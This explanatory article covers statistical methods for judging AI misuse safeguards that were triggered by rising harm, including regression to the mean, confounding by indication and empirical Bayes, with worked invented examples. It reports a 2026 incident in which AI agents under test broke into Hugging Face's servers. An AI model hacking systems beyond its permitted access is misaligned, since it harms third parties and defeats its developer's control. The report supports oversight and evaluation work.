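# Measuring the effect of AI safeguards that were switched on because harm had risen

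## Safeguards that follow harm, and the records used to judge them

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people from doing harm with a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or image generator. Examples are a filter that blocks certain requests, a usage limit that caps how much one person can generate, and an account restriction that shuts out a user who has broken the rules. Developers build some safeguards in before release and add or tighten others afterwards because harm has gone up. Developers and regulators then want to know how much the new or tightened safeguards reduced harm. This is hard to measure because the rise in harm that led the developer to act also distorts comparisons of harm with and without the safeguard. Epidemiologists have worked out methods for the same problem, which arises when doctors give drugs to patients whose condition is getting worse.

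A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that some people use to write fraudulent emails (all numbers here are invented). The company keeps an *incident log*, a record of harmful events, and its staff have set a limit of 50 logged cases per 100,000 conversations in a week. When the rate reaches 60, the company switches on a filter, and the next week the rate is 40. Logged misuse has fallen by a third, but the company can credit the filter with the whole fall only if the rate would have stayed at 60 without it, which nobody was able to observe.

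### What switches a safeguard on

The company in the example follows a *threshold rule*: it switches a safeguard on when logged harm passes a set level. Developers who have publicly explained their decisions have often given less precise reasons.

Public harm can lead a developer to change a whole platform, as when xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok in January 2026 after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people. A developer can also act on individual users. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*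 (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a milder step from the same announcement, in which ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence.

In these cases the user's own earlier conduct triggers the safeguard. The October announcement also includes safeguards that don't depend on the user's conduct. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter weapons limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violent intent. Those limits will then depend on past conduct only for adults.

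An incident can also change how a developer works internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing. These measures apply to systems still in development, but they followed harm, as safeguards on a public platform can. OpenAI's reasons for them also included early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety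 framework.

None of these triggers is a published numerical limit on logged harm. xAI acted after an outcry. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) noted that the October limits came while AI companies faced growing scrutiny over young users. Accounts of those limits describe warning signs in words. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says its criteria for referring users to the police are flexible because a user may pose an imminent danger without typing a target, a means and a time. The numbers in the August document measure other things. For example, when the monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

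"Critical" is also a threshold, but it is based on what a model could help someone do, whereas the threshold rules discussed here are based on what people have already done with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that under its members' safety frameworks, staff typically test a model, and if it crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add protections and assess the remaining risk. Developers may well also run rules based on past use inside their abuse-detection systems without publishing them.

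Who or what decides to switch on a safeguard matters a good deal for measuring its effect. When a logged number triggers the safeguard, an analyst with the log can reconstruct every decision. But a person may decide because of a newspaper story, a lawsuit or the tone of a conversation, and the analyst may find no record of the reason.

### What the records contain

The fullest record is the developer's own usage data. OpenAI describes automated systems that scan content and behaviour for possible violations, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches known files. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's past behaviour. They may find a violation, pass the case on for closer review or dismiss it. A developer with such a system can in principle link each confirmed case to an account, a date and the safeguards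 in force that day. The developer also knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate a *logged harm rate*, which is the number of recorded harmful events divided by a measure of use.

The *true harm rate* has the same denominator but counts every harmful event, recorded or not. The gap between the two rates depends on the *detection rate*, which is the share of harmful events that reach the log. A safeguard can change that share.

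Outsiders see only part of this record. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. In its October announcement, the company also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations behind that figure. If the next figure is 300, the increase could come from more violence, more users or closer review.

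OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. The report is meant to cover violence prevention and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, though Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to particular measures. The first edition will cover July to December 2026. Because the October safeguards were due to start rolling out a few weeks after the announcement, that period will include at least four months without them and less than two with them, and readers will be tempted to compare the two.

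Public incident databases draw instead on press reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that launched in November 2020 and had collected more than 1,200 incidents by the time of Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Each entry gathers reports about a harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system. One entry may cover a single event, while another covers many related events that journalists treated as one story. The database is useful for learning how harm comes about, and Hoffmann used it to sort incidents by mechanism, from deliberate misuse to failures of human oversight. She warns, however, that the mix of incidents need not match their prevalence in the world, because journalists favour events that grab attention or bear on a current debate. The database is also hard to use for judging a safeguard, because an outcry in the press can both push a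 developer to act and increase the number of entries. Entries may then fall only because reporters have moved on.

The newest kind of record comes from legal duties to report. California's rules, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition takes in four things:

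- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
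- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could use the description to mention the safeguards then in force, but the statute does not require this information or any measure of use. Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

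New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, it largely shares California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The 72 hours start when developers determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports must contain the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The state's first aggregated report is due in 2028.

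These reporting duties cover very little of the misuse that a filter on a public chatbot is meant to stop. Even the Hugging Face attack, which some 700 AI agents joined, fell outside them. A deputy director of California's emergency office told a state hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. The public knows of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company has since asked for a stricter law. Fraudulent emails and sexualised images will almost never appear in reports made under these duties, so measuring a safeguard's effect on everyday misuse requires the developer's own data.

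### What counts as the effect of a safeguard

In the invented example, the filter's effect is the difference between the fraud rate in the second week with the filter on and what the rate would have been that week, among the same users, with the filter off. The company logged 40 cases per 100,000 conversations with the filter on. If the rate would have been 45 without it, the filter prevented 5 cases per 100,000 conversations. If the rate would have been 70, it prevented 30. No log can contain the rate without the filter, because the filter was on that week.

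Some notation makes this easier to handle. Let *A* stand for the safeguard, with *A* = 1 when it is on and *A* = 0 when it is off. Let *L* stand for the logged condition that triggers it, here the first week's rate of 60. Let *Y* stand for later harm, here the second week's 40. Ideally *Y* is the true harm rate, though in practice analysts usually have to make do with the logged one. Write *Y*(1) for the later harm that would occur with the safeguard on and *Y*(0) for the later harm that would occur with it off. The effect is then

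E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)],

where E means an average, taken over many accounts or, for a single platform, over the ways chance might have turned out. A negative number means that the safeguard lowers harm.

Most safeguards run for longer than a week and may go on and off repeatedly, so a single *A* is too little. With two decisions the order of events is *L*₀, *A*₀, *L*₁, *A*₁, *Y*: the developer reads the log, decides, reads the log again, decides again, and harm follows. What the analyst compares over such a stretch is a pair of strategies. A *strategy* is a full rule for when the safeguard is on. "Always" is a strategy and so is "never", and so is "on in any week after the log has passed 50". If *g* and *h* are two strategies, the effect of following *g* instead of *h* is

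E[*Y*(*g*)] − E[*Y*(*h*)],

with both averages referring to the same period and the same users. A platform or an account lives through only one history, so an observer sees the outcome of at most one of the two.

A question about a safeguard's effect must specify which strategies to compare. OpenAI might ask what its account pauses achieve compared with ending chats and never pausing anyone, or what would change if it paused accounts after the first ended chat instead of after several. Both questions are reasonable, and they can have quite different answers.

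### Why laboratory tests leave the question open

A laboratory test might supply the missing figure. Testers can send the same thousand prompts to a chatbot with the filter on and again with it off. Past harm doesn't affect which prompts go through the filter, which is an advantage over any log. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways developers run such checks, including bounty programmes that pay people for finding weaknesses and outside "red teams" who try to break the protections.

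The trouble is that testers choose the attempts. On a public platform the harm rate depends on how many people try to misuse the system as well as on how often they succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that half of all fraudulent requests succeed without the filter and that testers find the filter cuts this to one in ten. In the first week 120 requests per 100,000 conversations produced the 60 logged cases. Two very different second weeks would each put 40 cases in the log. In one, there are again 120 requests, but users have passed around a wording that slips past the filter, and a third of the requests succeed. Without the filter there would have been 60 cases, so it prevented 20. In the other, the filter works exactly as it did in the laboratory while requests jump to 400. Without it there would have been 200 cases, so it prevented 160. The test result is the same for both weeks,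 and so is the log. (The sums assume that every case reaches the log and that the filter does not change how many people try.)

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues treat this gap as a separate step in the argument in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Their hypothetical developer first uses red teams to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then enters that estimate in an "uplift model" to calculate how far the added effort would deter misuse. The second step relies on assumptions about how would-be misusers behave, which a red team cannot observe. When misuse is too rare and grave for a developer to wait for cases to accumulate, a test combined with a model may be the best evidence available. Everyday misuse leaves thousands of log entries, so it makes sense to use them to examine what happened.

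### Two simple comparisons

Analysts who turn to the log usually make one of two comparisons. The *before-and-after comparison* sets harm after the safeguard came on against harm just before, on the same platform or accounts. When *L* is the earlier harm rate, this is

E[*Y* − *L* | *A* = 1],

where the vertical bar means "among the cases in which". For the fraud filter it comes to 40 − 60 = −20. The *on-versus-off comparison* takes all the periods or accounts with the safeguard and sets their harm against that of all those without it:

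E[*Y* | *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0].

It needs a longer record. Suppose the company reviews a year in which the filter was on for 10 weeks, averaging 45 logged cases per 100,000 conversations, and off for 42 weeks, averaging 30 (also invented numbers). The difference between on and off weeks is +15, as if the filter had caused fraud, even though the before-and-after comparison for the same filter gave −20.

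E[*Y* | *A* = 1] is the average over the weeks when the filter was on. E[*Y*(1)] is the average over all weeks, had the filter been on in every one of them. Neither average is itself the effect of the filter. If the company tossed a coin each week to decide whether to use the filter, the two averages would agree apart from chance, because the weeks with the filter would be like the weeks without it. Under a threshold rule, *L* determines whether the filter is on, and the weeks with the filter are the ones that followed a bad week, so the two averages can differ.

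## When simple comparisons overstate the effect and when they understate it

The before-and-after comparison of the fraud filter gave −20 and the on-versus-off comparison gave +15, because each of them mixes the filter's effect with something else. The before-and-after case is the easier one to take apart. Whenever the safeguard came on, the later harm *Y* is by definition *Y*(1). Adding and subtracting *Y*(0), the harm that would have followed without the safeguard, splits the observed change in two:

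E[*Y* − *L* | *A* = 1] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *A* = 1] + E[*Y*(0) − *L* | *A* = 1].

The first term on the right is the true effect of the safeguard in the cases where the developer used it. The second is the *background change*, the change in harm that would have occurred over the same period without the safeguard. The observed change is the sum of the two. Hirst, Mountain and Maher (2004), in *Sources of error in road safety scheme evaluation*, write the same identity for changes to roads as *B* = *S* + *N*, where *B* is the observed change in yearly accidents, *S* is the part that the road scheme caused and *N* is the rest. They divide *N* into national trends, local changes in traffic and the effect of chance on the earlier count.

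A before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of a helpful safeguard if harm would have fallen anyway, and understates it if harm would have risen. If fraud would have dropped to 45 without the filter, the fraud filter's −20 includes a background change of −15, and the filter's effect is only −5. If fraud would have climbed to 70, the background change is +10 and the effect is −30. When the background rise is larger than the safeguard's effect, harm goes up even though the safeguard works.

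The identity applies only to cases where the developer used the safeguard. A filter switched on during a fraud wave has more fraud to stop than it would in a quiet week, so even an unbiased estimate from those cases may not apply to leaving the filter on all the time.

### Chance, growth and passing crazes

Background change has several sources, and some invented cases show roughly how large it can be. In the first, a company runs many chatbot products of similar size and counts the misuse cases in each one every week. Each product has its own true weekly rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 20 and a variance of 20. The gamma distribution is a common model for positive quantities that vary between units. Each product's weekly count varies by chance around its true rate, following a Poisson distribution. This is the standard model for counts of independent events,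 and its variance equals its mean. One product has 30 cases in a week, and the company switches on a safeguard.

A count of 30 may come from a product with a true rate of 30, or from one with a lower rate that had a bad week. Rates near 20 are much more common than rates near 30, so bad luck is probably part of the explanation. With these two distributions, Bayes' theorem implies that the average true rate among products that log 30 is a weighted average of 20 and 30. The weights depend on how much of the variation in counts comes from real differences between products and how much comes from chance. Here each contributes a variance of 20, so the weights are equal and the average is 25.

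Without any safeguard, the product would have about 25 cases the next week. A useless safeguard would therefore seem to cut harm by 17%, from 30 to 25. A safeguard that truly cuts harm by 20% would bring the count down to 20 and seem to cut harm by 33%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A lower count tends to follow an unusually high one because part of the high count was chance. A threshold rule selects products for their high counts, so it will regularly select some whose counts were high only by chance.

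A before-and-after comparison understates a safeguard's effect if harm would have kept growing without it. Suppose that users are passing around a new way to misuse a product, and harm rises by 10% a week. With no safeguard, 100 cases a week would become 146 after four weeks. A safeguard that halves harm would bring this down to 73, so the comparison would show a cut of only 27%. After eight weeks there would be 107 cases a week, more than when the safeguard was switched on, even though there would be twice as many without it.

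In the last case, the misuse is a craze that has already peaked, and harm falls by 30% a week as people lose interest. After four weeks, only 24 of the original 100 weekly cases remain, so a useless safeguard would appear to have cut harm by 76%. The surge of image requests to Grok that preceded xAI's restrictions may have followed a similar pattern.

Growth and decline build up over time, so an analyst can limit their influence by looking only at the first week after the safeguard is switched on. In that week, a safeguard that halves harm seems to cut growing harm by 45%, close to the true 50%. A short window doesn't reduce regression to the mean, which has its full effect in the first week. The analyst also can't always tell from the earlier log which case applies. An isolated jump suggests chance, but harm from a craze climbs steadily before it fades, and until the peak its log can look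 like lasting growth.

### Comparing weeks with the safeguard to weeks without it

The on-versus-off comparison avoids using the spike as a baseline, but under a threshold rule it can make an effective safeguard look harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a safeguard a platform would have 10 cases in a calm week and 40 in a dangerous one. The company uses a safeguard that halves harm, but only in dangerous weeks. It then records 20 cases in each week with the safeguard and 10 in each week without it, so the safeguard seems to double harm.

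The same device of adding and subtracting *Y*(0) shows what went wrong:

The difference in average harm (*Y*) between cases with the safeguard on (*A* = 1) and cases with it off (*A* = 0) equals the safeguard's average effect in the cases where it was on, plus the difference in average harm the two groups would have had without it: E[*Y* | *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *A* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) | *A* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *A* = 0]).

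The first term is again the safeguard's true effect in the weeks when the company used it, here 20 − 40 = −20. The bracket is the difference in harm between the two groups of weeks if neither had the safeguard, here 40 − 10 = +30. The sum is +10. The safeguard would have to cut harm by more than three quarters to look useful in this comparison.

Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, after the "indication", a doctor's reason for prescribing a treatment. The bias arises because treatment goes to the cases already expected to do worse. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, patients who take it may die more often than those who don't, even when the drug saves lives. The +15 for the fraud filter could have arisen the same way. If fraud would have averaged 65 cases per 100,000 conversations in the ten filtered weeks had the filter been off, then the filter prevented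 20 cases per 100,000, and the +15 combines that −20 with a +35 difference between bad weeks and ordinary ones.

Companies sometimes leave a safeguard on after harm subsides, which changes the bias. Suppose the company in the example keeps the safeguard on for three calm weeks after each dangerous one. It logs 5 cases in each of those calm weeks, so the weekly average with the safeguard drops to 8.75, compared with 10 without it. The safeguard now seems to cut harm by 12.5%, still far below the true 50%.

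The bias can reverse, so that the comparison overstates the effect, if the company is also slow to react. Take an eight-week cycle in which harm is at 40 for two weeks and at 10 for the other six. The company switches the safeguard on after the first bad week and leaves it on through the second bad week and five calm ones. The weeks without the safeguard are one bad week and one calm week, averaging 25. If the safeguard is useless, the weeks with it average 15, and it seems to cut harm by 40%. A safeguard that halves harm seems to cut it by 70%. The direction of the bias depends on which group of weeks would have been worse without the safeguard, and that depends on how quickly the company switches it on and how long it waits before switching it off. A working safeguard also lowers the harm readings that the company later uses to decide whether to keep it on, which epidemiologists call treatment-confounder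 feedback.

### Road treatments and the empirical Bayes correction

Road engineers have dealt with regression to the mean for decades, because they put traffic signals, cameras and new layouts where there have been many crashes. Its size is easiest to see on untreated roads. The appendix *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* groups road segments in three US states by their number of crashes in one three-year period and gives their crashes in the next. In Utah, where the 3,699 one-mile segments were largely unaltered, total crashes barely changed, but they fell by 14% on segments that had at least one crash in the first period. In California, where crashes per segment were much rarer, they fell by 52% on such segments, although the state's total rose by 14%. If an agency had put useless signs on those California segments between the two periods, a simple before-and-after comparison would have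 shown crashes there falling by about half.

A road-safety programme in Flanders came close to a natural test of a threshold rule. In 2002 the Flemish government selected 1,014 dangerous spots using crashes from 1997 to 1999. A spot qualified if it had at least three injury crashes and a severity score of 15, with one point for each slight injury, three for each serious injury and five for each death. No rebuilding took place before 2003, so crashes from 2000 to 2002 came after the selection period but before treatment. *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues) examined 169 of the spots with the most injury crashes and 143 with at least three severe ones. It found that injury crashes fell by 13% and severe crashes by 36% before any treatment.

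Part of that fall was a general trend, which De Pauw and colleagues removed by comparing the spots with all Flemish intersections on regional roads. That left falls of 5% for injury crashes and 21% for severe ones. These figures give more weight to spots with many crashes. When the researchers averaged across spots instead, regression to the mean came to almost 9% for injury crashes and 37% for severe ones. The 37% is less reliable because 33 of the 143 spots had no severe crashes in the later period, and percentage changes are unstable when counts are near zero. With either weighting, severe crashes, which are rarer, regressed more than injury crashes.

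Engineers correct for this with the *empirical Bayes* method, which combines a site's own record with the record of similar sites. According to the lecture slides *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), English researchers introduced it to road safety in 1981 and the engineer Ezra Hauer later refined it. In the form that Hirst and colleagues give, the estimate of a site's expected count before treatment is

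*M* = *w*μ + (1 − *w*)*X*, with *w* = 1/(1 + μ/*K*).

*X* is the site's logged count, and μ is the count that a statistical model predicts for sites of its kind over the same period. *K* measures how alike such sites are. When *K* is larger, their true rates cluster more tightly around μ, so μ receives more weight. The analyst then scales *M* by the general trend and compares the result with the count after treatment. In the invented chatbot example, μ and *K* are both 20, so *w* is one half and *M* is 25, as before.

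Under the same formula, rare events also regress more. If *K* stays at 20 but misuse is ten times rarer, μ is 2. A product that logs 3 cases is then 50% above the average, as the product with 30 cases was. But *w* is now 0.91 and *M* is about 2.1, so a useless safeguard seems to cut harm by 30% instead of 17%. Developers watch the most serious kinds of misuse most closely, and these are usually the rarest, so their before-and-after figures deserve the most suspicion.

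The correction can change the conclusion about whether a measure worked. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) evaluated new traffic signals at 13 Minnesota intersections, using 79 similar intersections for reference. A conventional comparison that allowed for the general trend showed a 38% fall in injury accidents. The empirical Bayes estimate was a 23% fall, with a 95% interval from a 43% fall to a 5% rise, so the data no longer ruled out the signals having no effect on injury accidents. For all accidents, the two estimates were closer, with falls of 30% and 25%.

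The estimated effect depends heavily on which sites count as similar. Only 14% of the Minnesota reference intersections had enough accidents to qualify for a signal on that ground, and the report raises the question of whether sites that no engineer would have treated belong in the reference group. The age of the data also matters. Hirst and colleagues point out that accident risk tends to decline over the years, so a model built on old data predicts too many accidents and exaggerates the effect of a new scheme. In their worked example, risk falls by 5% a year and the model's data are on average 12.5 years older than the period under study, so the model predicts nearly twice as many accidents as it should. Misuse of AI can rise or fall, and it changes much faster than road risk, so a developer's reference rates could be out of date within months.

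### Whether a long baseline is enough

Some road researchers think the method isn't worth the effort. De Pauw and colleagues report that Sharma and Datta, in 2007, compared evaluations with and without the correction and got similar results when they used three to five years of crash data. They concluded that regression to the mean becomes insignificant with three or more years. The Federal Highway Administration likewise advises agencies to average the latest three to five years, provided that conditions at the site have not changed. The Flemish results count against a general rule, since the spots there regressed despite three-year periods. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. De Pauw and colleagues cite a review by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik in which regression to the mean was 20–30% in three of seven cases and negligible in the other four.

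Both sides can be right, because the number of events matters more than the number of years. If the chatbot product averages 30 cases a week over four weeks, instead of logging 30 in a single week, *w* drops to 0.2 and a useless safeguard seems to cut harm by only 7%. For the misuse that is ten times rarer, a four-week baseline reduces the false effect only from 30% to 24%. James (2021) found it possible to estimate the bias from the number of years of data, the share of high-collision sites that engineers select, and the mean and spread of the whole population of sites. A long baseline is also less reliable for AI products, because the model, its users and their tricks may all have been different when it began.

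Another remedy is to choose the sites, wait, and use the waiting period as the baseline. De Pauw and colleagues credit this idea to Maher and Mountain, and note that a delay may meet opposition. A company that waited a week after the count of 30 would log about 25 cases in that week, which is the right baseline, but misuse would continue for that week without the safeguard. Using the weeks before the spike as the baseline avoids the delay. Under a threshold rule, however, those weeks all stayed below the limit, so their average is somewhat too low and makes the safeguard look less effective than it is.

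Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, advise correcting for regression to the mean whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for estimating its safety. An account pause that follows several flagged chats meets this condition. A developer with many thousands of accounts can use similar accounts as a reference group, since it can see how much flagged activity they produce. A developer that filters a single chatbot has no such group and would have to estimate μ and *K* from other products or from the chatbot's own past.

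### The earnings dip before job training

Empirical Bayes adjusts for chance variation in the count, but not for a real, temporary surge like the craze that had peaked. Labour economists face the same problem in reverse when they study job training, because people enrol when their earnings are low and the training is meant to raise them.

In the early 1970s the economist Orley Ashenfelter ran an evaluation office at the US Department of Labor. As he recalls in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor* (2014), his team linked the records of people in a federal training programme to their Social Security earnings, then subtracted the change in earnings among a random sample of workers from the change among trainees. This design, called *difference-in-differences*, is meant to remove whatever would have happened to everybody. But trainees' earnings had tended to drop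 sharply just before they enrolled, a pattern economists named *Ashenfelter's dip* after his 1978 paper on it. The estimated benefit of training therefore depended heavily on which months the team used as the baseline. Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment would solve the problem transparently and credibly.

Subtracting the change in another group fails here because that group had no dip to recover from. The same problem arises with the chatbot products. A product that logged 20 cases, exactly the average, would log about 20 again the next week, so subtracting its change of zero from the other product's fall of 5 removes none of the false effect. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the general point that selection on past outcomes violates the design's assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without treatment.

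A later randomised trial of a large US training programme, the National JTPA Study, kept some applicants out of the programme as a control group, which showed how earnings changed without it. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, reports that the controls' average earnings returned to their level before the dip within six months and, for every group except adult men, then rose above it. A before-and-after comparison would have counted that recovery as an effect of training. Difference-in-differences also tended to overstate the benefit, mainly because earnings did not grow similarly in most groups of eligible non-participants.

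What prompts people to enrol also matters. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that changes in labour force status, such as losing a job, predicted enrolment better than earnings did. Matching trainees to non-trainees with a similar estimated chance of enrolling greatly reduced the bias. An analyst of AI safeguards faces the same question when a newspaper story, rather than the logged rate, prompted the developer to act.

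Richer data can bring such estimates close to those from experiments. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used US tax records to predict what trainees would have earned without training, and checked the results against 37 randomised trials. After adjustment for sampling noise, the typical error was $1,717 in annual earnings, compared with $3,960 and $4,485 for two older methods. The improvement came from combining long work histories with models flexible enough to use them. The paper also cites a study of Facebook advertising in which similar methods remained badly biased, because Facebook targeted the ads using bidding information that the researchers couldn't see. A developer with a full record of why it switched on a safeguard can adjust for those reasons, while outsiders with only the harm counts are more like the advertising researchers.

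*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) adds that a dip before treatment may also reflect anticipation, as when people change their behaviour because they expect to enrol. If a developer announces a limit two weeks ahead, some users may rush to make requests before it takes effect. The weeks before the limit would then look worse than usual, so comparing them with the weeks after would overstate the limit's effect.

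### Timestamps where nothing happened

*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) offers a way to measure this kind of bias directly, using web logs. It examines whether an answer from an AI chatbot leads people to search more on Google. People often consult a chatbot during a burst of online activity, such as planning a trip, and would have kept searching anyway. The burst is comparable to the surge in misuse that leads to a safeguard being switched on, because both bring about the event being studied and also affect what follows.

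Iannelli and Ai studied chatbot answers that a panel of consenting users received after at least five page views in half an hour, with no other answer in the previous hour. For each answer, they placed "inert timestamps" in the same person's log at moments of similar recent browsing when no answer had arrived. Compared with ordinary moments of the day, searches rose after these timestamps by 76% as much as they did after real answers (95% interval, 64% to 88%), even though the timestamps could not have caused anything. Timestamps placed at quiet moments, with no recent browsing, reproduced none of the increase.

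A before-and-after comparison gave the opposite sign. Searches in the half hour after a chatbot answer were at 0.48 of their level in the half hour before, but about four fifths of that drop also appeared at matched timestamps with no answer. The same logs therefore showed both a large apparent increase and a large apparent decrease, much as the fraud filter produced +15 and −20, and most of each change also appeared when nothing had happened.

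Iannelli and Ai then compared the real answers only with moments that had closely similar recent activity. The apparent increase shrank from 2.87 searches an hour to 0.79, and the inert share fell to 7%, although its interval ran from −34% to 34%. In simulations, however, the method reported an effect where none existed when the timing of events depended on parts of a user's history that the matching ignored, and a single realistic round of inert timestamps could not reveal the error. Real events may also reflect intentions that logs do not record.

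A developer could run the same check on a safeguard by finding weeks when misuse had risen just as much but the safeguard stayed off, then measuring how far harm fell afterwards. That fall is an estimate of the background change. The check is possible only if such weeks exist, and it can mislead if staff left the safeguard off because they had reason to think the surge would pass.

The direction of the bias for a safeguard that truly lowers harm depends on the situation and the comparison:

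| Situation | Comparison | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| The developer acts on a spike that was partly chance | Before-and-after | Overstates the effect |
| The developer acts on a real surge that was about to fade | Before-and-after | Overstates the effect |
| Harm is growing and would have kept growing | Before-and-after | Understates the effect, and harm may even rise |
| The treated product had a temporary spike and the comparison products did not | Difference-in-differences | Overstates the effect |
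| The safeguard is on only while harm is high | On-versus-off | Understates the effect, and the safeguard may seem to cause harm |
| The safeguard comes on late in a surge and stays on through calm weeks | On-versus-off | Can overstate the effect |

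## Why adjusting for past harm fails, and how the g-formula works

When a safeguard comes on mainly where harm has been high, an analyst can compare accounts with equally bad records to see whether those that then got the safeguard did less harm than those that didn't. Statisticians call this *adjusting* for past harm. It works if the developer makes a single decision and past harm is the only reason for it. But developers usually decide more than once, and after the first decision an account's record is partly a result of the safeguard. A user may have a clean record because they are harmless or because a filter blocked everything they tried.

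Past harm is then a *time-varying confounder*, a condition that changes over time and affects both later treatment and later outcomes. The safeguard also changes the record that guides the next decision, which is the treatment-confounder feedback mentioned earlier. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. A patient's level of disability predicts both whether they get the drug and whether they survive, and the drug reduces disability. On an AI platform, warning flags on accounts can play the same role as disability.

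### Two decisions about a thousand accounts

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 equally active accounts and switches a safeguard on for half of them, chosen without regard to their conduct. This first decision is *A*₀. Over the next month, each account has a 20% chance of getting a high-harm flag, *L*₁, from the company's monitoring system if it has the safeguard and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The company then makes a second decision, *A*₁, and puts the safeguard on 90% of flagged accounts and 20% of unflagged ones, regardless of whether they had it before.

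Later harm, *Y*, is the number of misuse cases per account in the following month, and every case reaches the log. Unflagged accounts average 4 cases with the safeguard off and 2 with it on. Flagged accounts average 20 with it off and 10 with it on. The second safeguard therefore halves later harm in both groups, while the first affects later harm only by changing which accounts get a flag. With these numbers, the log looks like this:

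| Safeguard at first (*A*₀) | Flag (*L*₁) | Safeguard later (*A*₁) | Accounts | Average later harm (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | Off | 320 | 4 |
| On | No | On | 80 | 2 |
| On | Yes | Off | 10 | 20 |
| On | Yes | On | 90 | 10 |
| Off | No | Off | 160 | 4 |
| Off | No | On | 40 | 2 |
| Off | Yes | Off | 30 | 20 |
| Off | Yes | On | 270 | 10 |

Comparing accounts with and without the safeguard in the second month makes it look harmful. The 480 accounts with it average 8.0 cases, compared with 5.2 for the 520 accounts without it. This is ordinary confounding by indication, since three quarters of the accounts with the safeguard had flags, while only 8% of the others did.

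The company might instead compare the 170 accounts that had the safeguard both times with the 190 that never had it. The two groups average 6.2 and 6.5 cases, so the safeguard seems to have almost no effect. But 53% of the always-on accounts have flags, compared with 16% of the never-on accounts, even though the safeguard makes flags much rarer. This reversal comes from the second decision, when the company seldom gives the safeguard to unflagged accounts and seldom leaves flagged accounts without it. As a result, most unflagged accounts drop out of the always-on group, and most flagged accounts drop out of the never-on group.

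### What adjustment removes

To adjust for the flag, the analyst compares accounts with and without the safeguard, separately for flagged and unflagged accounts, then averages the two differences. Later harm is 10 cases lower with the safeguard among flagged accounts and 2 cases lower among unflagged ones. Since 400 of the 1,000 accounts are flagged, the average reduction is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The safeguard now looks helpful, but the estimate is only about half the true difference between always and never having it, which is 10.0.

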